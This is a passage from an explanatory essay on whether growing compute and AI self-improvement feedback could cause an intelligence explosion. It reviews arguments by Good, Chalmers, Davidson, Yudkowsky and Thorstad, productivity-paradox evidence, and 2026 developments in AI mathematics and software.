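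Advantages also add up over repeated contests. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2,882 with the chess program Komodo at 3,358. The program's expected score in one game is 94%. If we treat that as its chance of winning, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. In the historical chess data, a program with twice its opponent's compute scores about 60%. If there were no draws, it would win 68% of five-game matches and about 98% of 101-game matches.

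This is a good reason not to infer small effects from small differences in loss or test scores. It applies best to contests with one prize, where the reward depends on rank. A sprinter who wins by a hundredth of a second takes the gold medal, though the win hardly changes how fast people can run. A slightly better model might likewise win most of a market or a military contest without adding much to what machines can do. But markets for AI also have room for second-best models, since many users choose a cheaper one that is good enough. And a company that leads for seven weeks has little time to make its lead last.

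### The human brain

The difference between humans and other apes is a well-known example of a small difference with large effects. Over the past five or six million years, our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size, and humans went from a minor species to one that dominates the planet. If each doubling of computing power added the same amount of capability, a threefold increase would add only about 1.6 times as much capability as a single doubling.

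Branwen's comparison of species suggests that extra neurons usually bring diminishing returns. A mouse has 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly, and a cat has about 11 times as many as a mouse, but neither seems proportionally smarter. Humans have 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat. In his view, evolution kept producing larger brains despite the poor returns, and the results still transformed the world.

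People who believe in logarithmic returns explain the exception by saying that apes already had excellent perception, movement and social reasoning but almost no ability to use symbols, as in language and arithmetic. A modest change filled that gap and made the other abilities far more useful. The same people doubt this could happen in AI, because engineers work on every promising ability at once and copy each other's inventions, which species cannot do. Their opponents reply that nobody has shown this to be the only gap of its kind. They add that farming and industry brought later leaps with no increase in brain size, and that brilliant scientists have brains about as large as anyone else's.

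These last examples also make the brain weaker evidence about compute. People had brains of modern size for hundreds of thousands of years before they began farming, so most of their present power comes from knowledge that many generations accumulated and shared. The comparison with apes shows that one missing ability can hold back a capable system, but it does not show how fast capability grows with computing power.

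Reasoning training is the closest recent parallel in AI, and it supports part of each side's case. Language models already knew a great deal but could not reliably work through long problems, and a small amount of additional training closed much of that gap. So a small addition of compute can again produce a large jump in capability. But the lead OpenAI gained with its first reasoning model, released in September 2024, did not last as long as humans' lead over other apes. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 followed 130 days later.

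## Whether feedback can overcome diminishing returns

People designed nearly all the machines discussed so far, although AI now does a growing share of the design work. Many who accept that returns to compute diminish argue that this will matter much less once machines design their successors, because every improvement will then also improve the designer.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premise

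In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identifies the premise this argument depends on most. His "proportionality thesis" is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 such steps, the latest machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer.

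Chalmers describes several ways the thesis could be false. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total gain of only about 21%, even after infinitely many generations. If the gains shrink more slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence can grow without limit, but it takes about 620 generations to double.

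The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, because a steady 10% gain on one scale becomes a shrinking percentage gain on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers accepts that the argument probably fails on some rescaled measures, and limits it to measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence. He also restates the argument without referring to intelligence. This version applies to any ability, such as programming, if having more of it lets a system build successors with proportionately more.

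Even if the thesis is true, it does not determine how fast machines improve. If each generation takes two years, gains of 10% per generation amount to exponential growth of about 5% a year. An explosion also requires the generations to get shorter. Chalmers combines the thesis with an older argument about speed, in which each generation of machines thinks twice as fast as the last. If the first generation takes two years, the next takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. He notes that physics rules out the infinity, but thinks machines could still go far beyond human ability before reaching a limit.

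### The condition for accelerating growth

The equation for new ideas, which Whitfill and colleagues used to model better algorithms, makes the question more precise:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·R^λ.

A is again the efficiency of the algorithms, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and R now stands for all research work, whether people or machines do it. If AI does all the research, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A·H, where H is the amount of hardware, and

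growth rate of A ∝ H^λ·A^(λ−β).

With fixed hardware, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expresses this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, that researchers can estimate from data. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles the capacity to do research.

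The table shows three cases in which λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| r | Efficiency gain when total research doubles | Successive doubling times, in months | Time to become 1,024 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.6-fold | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 75 years |
| 1 | 2-fold | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 2 | 4-fold | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 3.3 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, since β is always above zero. Diminishing returns therefore rule out an explosion only if they push r below 1. Growth stays exponential only if r is exactly 1, which Kurzweil's basic feedback model assumes.

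In the last case, efficiency would become infinite after about three years and five months. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1, for example as algorithms approach the best possible ones. The amount of progress before then matters more than the predicted infinity. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one.

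### Fixed and growing hardware

If hardware also grows, progress can stay exponential even when r is below 1. The growth rate of efficiency then settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of hardware. For example, if r is 2/3 and hardware doubles every year, efficiency doubles every six months, compared with every 18 months without the feedback. Feedback can therefore triple the rate of progress without causing an explosion, but progress slows if hardware stops growing. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before fits this case and an r above 1 equally well.

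AI could also help expand the hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. If software alone can't make growth accelerate, the three loops together still might. With r at 2/3, for instance, growth would accelerate if each doubling of software efficiency also led to at least 41% more hardware, though the pace would be limited by how fast builders could supply that hardware.

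In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that the software loop might be enough without additional chips. They conclude that developers might find ways around two obstacles: the months it takes to train a new model from scratch and the compute that experiments require.

*Agreements Have a Clock* models the combined effect of feedback and growing hardware. Its capability index runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The paper assumes that the elasticity of research to compute is one half. It also assumes that better models speed up research, so that with the same compute, research is ten times as fast at 1 as at 0. The table shows how long the index takes to rise from 0 to 1 under the paper's equations, with and without each effect.

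| | Compute doubles every six months | Compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Better models speed up research | 18 months | 32 months |
| Better models do not speed up research | 30 months | 81 months |

Growing compute and feedback contribute about equally. Progress accelerates even with fixed compute, with the first half of the index taking 24 months and the second half fewer than 8. But this acceleration follows from the assumed tenfold speed-up, for which the paper gives no measurements. The paper also assumes the elasticity of one half. The index ends at 1, so the example cannot show whether feedback would sustain growth beyond 1.

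### Yudkowsky on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the feedback to a nuclear chain reaction. The strength of a chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It was this slow because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. With the same k but no need for delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that improves by rewriting its own software can use each improvement to make the next one much sooner than an AI that has to wait for new chips.

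Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that self-improvement could stall. If returns are logarithmic, an AI that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself gets back about 7. Adding those 7 units to the 1,000 in the next round raises the return by less than 0.01.

He doubts that returns are this poor, because human evolution shows no sign of it. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Brains also grew while their design improved. A better design would have let a smaller brain do the same work with less energy, a significant saving given that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's supply. Since brains grew, he infers that better design had made additional brain tissue more valuable.

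Yudkowsky then supposes that the brain's own intelligence, instead of natural selection, drives the improvement. He thinks that under evolution, intelligence rose in proportion to the total selection pressure, or slightly faster. If intelligence is proportional to the total effort spent on improving it, and also sets the rate of that effort, it grows exponentially. If it rises even slightly faster than in proportion, growth accelerates towards infinity, and if it rises more slowly, growth is slower than exponential. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on a small difference in how intelligence rises with total effort, a relationship nobody has measured.

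Fossils are poor evidence for that shape. Yudkowsky admits that the returns are hard to quantify and that selection for intelligence probably strengthened over time. If it did, progress could have been steady even though returns were diminishing. Brain growth also shows that intelligence helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which is different from helping them design better brains.

The economist Robin Hanson objects to the method itself, because he distrusts new theories about unfamiliar situations. He prefers to extrapolate from earlier jumps in growth, such as those that came with farming and industry, and predicts another jump after which the economy would double every week to month. Yudkowsky replies that people who argue from historical parallels choose different ones and reach different answers. Kurzweil, for instance, chose Moore's law, while an online commenter chose past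 predictions of a new world, all of which had failed. This is a fair criticism of the precision of Hanson's forecast, but the measurement is still missing.

### Thorstad on growth that does not last

Thorstad accepts that the proportionality thesis may have held at some point in the history of computing, but doubts that it would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Chalmers supports the thesis by suggesting that Alan Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet led to the computer. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the start of a field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Turing also had contemporaries who were more intelligent but could not have designed a computer, so the example does not show that design ability rises with intelligence.

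Thorstad adds evidence that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the easy discoveries would already have been made. He also warns against extrapolating acceleration. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to the world's population that reached infinity in 2026, but population growth later slowed.

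The best answer to Thorstad is that falling research productivity does not imply an r below 1. One of his main examples is Moore's law, which took 18 times as much research effort to sustain in 2014 as in 1971. Effort doubled about 4.2 times in that period, while the number of transistors on a chip, at one doubling every two years, doubled about 21 times. So each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of the number of transistors. If chips had designed their successors, with a design ability proportional to their number of transistors, those returns would have been far more than enough for growth to accelerate.

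That last condition is doubtful, because a chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as good at design. Chip makers also spent much more on factories, and a count of research effort leaves out that spending. Thorstad's argument about duration is stronger. A high r in the past does not guarantee a high r after efficiency has improved another thousandfold, and the equation treats r as constant only for simplicity.

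### More capable models and more efficient ones

The equation for new ideas also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rejects this, arguing that no number of first-year computing students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the paper's model, every research task is necessary, and people must do the ones AI can't. Capability is the share α of tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is AI's output per unit of compute. Doing a task better with the same compute counts as a gain in efficiency.

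If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people must do limit progress. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

L is the number of human researchers, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. If σ is zero and AI does nine-tenths of the tasks, the ceiling is ten times what the people could do alone, as in Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic. If σ is instead 0.61, the paper's main value, the ceiling is about 370 times what the people could do alone.

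If AI becomes more capable but nothing else improves, it can do more of the research tasks, but the same amount of AI labour is spread across them. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and its chips can do the work of another 1,000. Its research capacity can never exceed that of 2,000 people, even if AI learns to do nearly every task. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, a fixed research force cannot sustain even exponential growth. More capable models therefore cannot sustain explosive growth on fixed hardware unless the same AI labour also comes to need less computing power.

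An explosion in this model requires the efficiency return and the capability return to both be above 1. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles, and the capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human tasks doubles. The paper's main estimates are 1.07 for the efficiency return (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the capability return (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). Both intervals include values below 1.

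In 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns were above 1. The paper cautions that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It expresses more confidence that efficiency is the tighter limit, as it was in 80% of the simulations.

For years, an efficiency return of 1.07 would give results little different from a return of exactly 1. Suppose that AI does all the research on fixed hardware, that λ is 1, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes nine months. With a return of exactly 1, a thousandfold gain takes seven and a half years. At 1.07, it takes a little over six, and efficiency becomes infinite after 17. At 2.52, the same gain takes just over two years. At 0.45, the fourth doubling alone takes almost ten years. The size of the return therefore matters at least as much as whether it exceeds 1.

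### How well researchers know the parameters

The table lists the inputs to these estimates, with yearly growth rates as multiples.

| Input | Main value | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | Prices of open models and three studies of training |
| Growth in research staff | 2.4-fold | 1.9 to 3.2 | Staff numbers at AI companies |
| Growth in time horizon | 6.9-fold | 4.8 to 10.6 | METR's tests since 2023 |
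| Share of that growth due to software | 46% | 31% to 71% | Whitfill and colleagues' model |
| How fast long tasks become rarer (exponent) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 96 METR tasks that people completed |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Models of the wider economy |
| Elasticity of research to compute | 0.5 | None given | Assumed in *Agreements Have a Clock* |

Researchers have measured the time horizon best, but it affects the result least because the capability return is usually well above 1. Efficiency matters most, and knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24% for all of that model's other inputs together. Yet the four estimates behind the main value range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The highest is the only one that measures the cost of running models, which determines how much AI labour a company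 has. It comes from a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025.

Estimates of r from other fields lie on both sides of 1. The paper collects values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for image recognition, and 1.89 for language models. How fast research staff grows is also uncertain. If it grew 1.6-fold a year, the figure Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI, the efficiency return would be almost 2 instead of 1.07.

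Counting experiments as an input has the opposite effect. The paper leaves out the compute that researchers use to test their ideas, and describes the need for it as one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. Suppose experiments count for a third of research input and labour for two thirds, as in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix, and experimental compute has grown fourfold a year. The same efficiency data then give an r of about 0.9. With fixed hardware, doubling AI labour would raise total research input by only 59%, so r would have to exceed 1.5 for growth to accelerate. Better algorithms might lower this threshold by reducing the compute each experiment needs, but none of these estimates measures that effect.

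## From machine capability to technological change

The need for experiments slows AI research, and most of what people want from capable machines depends on other slow steps too. For example, a promising molecule has to go through clinical trials before it becomes a medicine. The fifth premise of the argument from compute is that technology changes at the same pace as machine capability. Kurzweil assumed this when he imagined scientists who think a million times faster.

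### How one slow task limits the whole

Suppose an engineer spends an hour on the calculations for a design and another hour discussing it with the client. If a computer makes the calculations a thousand times faster, they take less than four seconds. The discussion still takes an hour, so the total time only halves. The table shows what happens if the speed of calculation doubles every year.

| Year | Speed of calculation | Time per design | Share of time spent calculating | Designs per eight-hour day |
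|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 120 minutes | 50% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 90 minutes | 33% | 5.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 75 minutes | 20% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 67.5 minutes | 11% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 61.9 minutes | 3% | 7.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 60.1 minutes | 0.1% | 8.0 |

At any moment, output grows at the rate s·g, where g is the growth rate of calculation speed and s is calculation's share of the total time. In this example, g is constant but s shrinks toward zero, so output growth does too.

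Economists call two tasks complements if more of one cannot easily make up for less of the other. When complements improve at different rates, the one that improves faster takes up a shrinking share of time and cost. If the tasks are good substitutes, people use more of the faster-improving one as it gets cheaper, and its share rises. For example, a car maker that can simulate thousands of crashes needs to build fewer test cars. In the borderline case, the share stays constant at s, and output is proportional to the speed of the improving task raised to the power s.

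The ceiling also rises if machines take over part of the slow task. If they halve the remaining human work every two years, output eventually doubles every two years, even if calculation already takes almost no time.

### Computers in the productivity statistics

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American output per hour had grown by almost 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, but had since grown only about half as fast, although computers had improved enormously. This mismatch became known as the productivity paradox.

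Part of the explanation is that s was small. Even in the early 1990s, computers made up only about 2% of American businesses' equipment and buildings. The economic historian Paul David added that new technologies raise productivity only after a delay, because people first have to reorganise their work. When American factories adopted electricity, many simply replaced the steam engine with one large motor. Productivity jumped only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened, when factories had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work.

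Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. In 2013, David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated how much of that growth came from information technology, counting both its use across the economy and efficiency gains in making it.

| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour | Part due to information technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.6% | 0.8 percentage points |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1% | 1.5 percentage points |
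| 2004–2012 | 1.6% | 0.6 percentage points |

These contributions are large for one group of technologies, making up two fifths to one half of all productivity growth. But they rose and then fell, whereas the argument from compute implies that they should have kept rising. Over the 38 years, they raised output per hour by a total of about 40%, while the number of transistors on a chip, at one doubling every two years, grew about 500,000-fold.

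Official statistics miss much of the benefit of free services such as search engines and online maps. In 2017, Chad Syverson examined whether such omissions could explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. He found that the missing output would have to be far larger than any plausible estimate.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether information technology's share of the economy was rising as runaway growth would require. In his model, growth accelerates without limit if information can replace other inputs so easily that its share of the economy approaches 100%.

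He looked for several signs of this in American data. Consumers would spend a growing part of their income on the goods that computing makes cheaper. Productivity growth would accelerate, capital would grow faster than output, and a growing share of income would go to the owners of capital rather than to workers.

Most of the tests were negative, including the one for productivity growth. Two were positive, because capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both risen. Both trends were slow, however, and Nordhaus estimated that at their current pace a singularity was roughly a century or more away.

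Later figures give little reason to revise the results. Output per hour in the United States grew nearly 3% in 2024, about the average for 1947 to 1973. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* found strong evidence that AI speeds up individual tasks (for example, 14% to 15% more customer problems solved per hour), but only small gains for whole companies and the economy.

However, the tests might give little warning of a real change. They reflect an economy in which computers could replace people at some tasks, but people were still needed for the rest. If AI learned to do nearly all of the remaining tasks, information could become a good substitute for labour within a few years, and extrapolating the old trends would not have predicted it.

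### Research outside computing

Technological change also depends on how much new knowledge each unit of research produces. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which measured the growing research effort behind Moore's law, found the same pattern in other fields. Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat rose at a fairly steady pace from the 1960s, while the research devoted to them grew several-fold. Across the American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity grew no faster. The paper calculated that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

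Computing is the exception. Each doubling of effort in the chip industry came with about five doublings of the number of transistors. In the economy as a whole, doubling productivity took about three doublings of effort. A forecast that applies the chip industry's returns on effort to all technology therefore overstates those returns about 15-fold.

Yet even returns this low would allow very fast change if research effort could grow as fast as compute. If effort grew fourfold a year, it would double three times in 18 months. By the historical relation, productivity would then double every 18 months, compared with about every 50 years in the past. The complementary tasks therefore matter more than the diminishing returns. Computing power can multiply the reasoning that goes into research, but field trials of a new crop still take a growing season.

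### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics changed faster in 2026 than in any earlier year. Within a few months, AI systems and people working closely with them solved dozens of open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls this unprecedented in the history of science. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

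On 6 October, OpenAI published solutions to 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, so most of the results are general proofs. The 372 include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, based on a list last updated in 2020. At that rate, resolving 90 of 500 problems would take about 29 years. The comparison is rough because the two lists contain different problems.

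The results are also cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total including failures was about $1,000 to $11,000 per solved problem.

The next steps are slower. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that a typical solution took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by a publicly available model, but that mathematicians will probably need years to understand what the breakthroughs are and how they work. Many of the papers are more than 100 pages long.

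The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which engineers use to split signals into frequencies, but its advantage is too small to matter in practice. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) still expects some of the ideas to prove useful once people understand them, as has happened with earlier mathematics. He adds that people could also let AI do the work of understanding and applying the ideas. If it can, the years of human study need not delay new technology, though mathematicians would lose much of what they value in their field.

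A fast rate of solutions may also be hard to sustain. After five rounds of 90 solutions, a list of 500 problems would have only 50 left. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that good conjectures are a limited resource, and that mathematicians have usually found new ones while struggling with old ones.

### Software in 2026

AI also improved quickly at programming, but the effect on finished products was much smaller. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that compared developers who used AI tools with those who did not. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. More apps appeared in the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

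These figures fit the example of the engineer and the client. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been about 36% of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is rough, since developers may also have used the tools to write longer programs or to start projects they did not intend to release.

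Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar loss inside companies. They used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents increased lines of code by 30%. The estimated increase in completed pieces of work was small and could be zero, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. They found no sign that completed work had become more complex.

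The delay came from code review, in which another programmer reads a change before the company uses it. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. AI had therefore sped up coding but added work to review, the slower task. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, which suggests that the tools complemented programmers more than they replaced them. Their data end in March 2026, before the strongest agents came out, and they counted a firm as an adopter even if many of its programmers rarely used the tools.

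Office workers report similar problems. In a survey of 6,000 people described by the Los Angeles Times (2026), respondents said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but they spent more than six hours a week checking its output, correcting mistakes and rerunning requests. Three quarters said they had become more productive, but only 13% of organisations reported significant business gains. Glean, an AI company, sponsors the institute behind the survey, and people judge their own time savings poorly, so the contrast between workers and organisations is more informative than the number of hours.

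### What separates mathematics from software

Ease of checking explains more of the difference between the two fields than the absence of physical steps, which they have in common because both consist of symbols on a computer. Mathematicians can write a proof in the language of Lean, a program that checks every step automatically. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean proof.

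Automatic checking lets people use work from contributors they have no reason to trust. In three evenings, an 18-year-old engineering student built a website where anyone with an AI agent can get open problems to work on. The site reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch on 26 November 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Many of the problems were minor questions about number sequences. Some of the proofs were valid but answered the wrong question, because someone had mistranslated the problem into Lean. People still have to check that translation, but a problem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

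Automated tests can check whether code runs and gives the expected results, but not whether it fits the rest of a product, will be easy to maintain, or does something customers want. A mathematical problem counts as solved once there is a correct proof, while an app has to compete for users' limited time. If we judged mathematics by a similar standard, such as how many people understand and use new theorems, its progress would look much slower too.

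In other sciences, ideas have to be checked against nature. The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that AI will produce many good hypotheses, but that testing them in the world is slow manual work. This argument has held up better than the essay's forecasts about AI itself, which have held up badly. Running many experiments at once produces more results, but each result takes just as long. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, even with unlimited computing power. Defector makes the same point about physics, where only experiments can decide between equally consistent theories.

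AI can sometimes replace experiments. For many proteins, AlphaFold 2 predicts in minutes a shape that would take months to determine in a laboratory. But it was trained on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century. Few fields have that much data, and without it, a simulation's assumptions limit its accuracy.

### Discoveries that grow more slowly than compute

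*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) describes mathematically how the number of discoveries could grow exponentially while lagging behind compute. In their model, an AI system proposes candidates, such as proofs or molecules, and a checker accepts or rejects them. The system keeps the accepted ones and trains on them before it proposes more.

Some discoveries are much easier to reach than others. Avestimehr and colleagues assume that the system proposes the j-th easiest discovery with a probability proportional to j^(−α), where α is greater than 1. It finds the easy ones early and then keeps proposing them, so the number of different discoveries grows only as the number of attempts to the power 1/α. If α is 2, a hundred times as many attempts yield ten times as many different discoveries.

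If compute doubles every τ years, the number of discoveries D after t years is at most about

D(t) ≲ (C₀/c)^(1/α) · 2^(t/(ατ)).

C₀ is the compute available at the start, and c is the compute needed to propose one candidate. The formula leaves out a constant factor. Discoveries double every ατ years instead of every τ years. This is the power law from the start of the argument, with an exponent of 1/α. The table shows the result if compute doubles every six months.

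| Field | α | Doubling time of discoveries | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems in mathematics | 1.05 | 6.3 months | 740-fold |
| Research mathematics | 1.2 | 7.2 months | 320-fold |
| Competition mathematics | 1.5 | 9 months | 100-fold |
| Elementary mathematics | 2 | 12 months | 32-fold |

Avestimehr and colleagues chose these values of α only as illustrations, and nobody has measured them. Their mathematical model also assumes that the system's chances of proposing each discovery stay within fixed bounds, however long it trains on its own results. A new generation of AI models can break that assumption by making hard problems much easier to reach, as happened in mathematics in 2026. The number of discoveries could then grow faster than the formula allows.

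The formula leaves out the cost of checking, which can matter more than α. With a fixed budget, the number of candidates a system can process is inversely proportional to c + v, where v is the cost of checking one candidate, in the same unit as c. If proposing a molecule costs $1 and testing it costs $99, making proposals free would let the system process only about 1% more molecules. Exponential growth in compute would then barely increase the number processed unless testing also became cheaper.

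Unreliable checks cause another problem as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose that 90% of candidates are wrong, 1% are new discoveries, and the rest repeat earlier ones. If a laboratory test accepts every correct candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones, almost half of the new results it accepts are false. If new discoveries become ten times rarer, that share rises to about 90%. The laboratory therefore needs better tests as discoveries become harder to find. Lean doesn't have this problem, because it rejects invalid proofs however rare the valid ones are.
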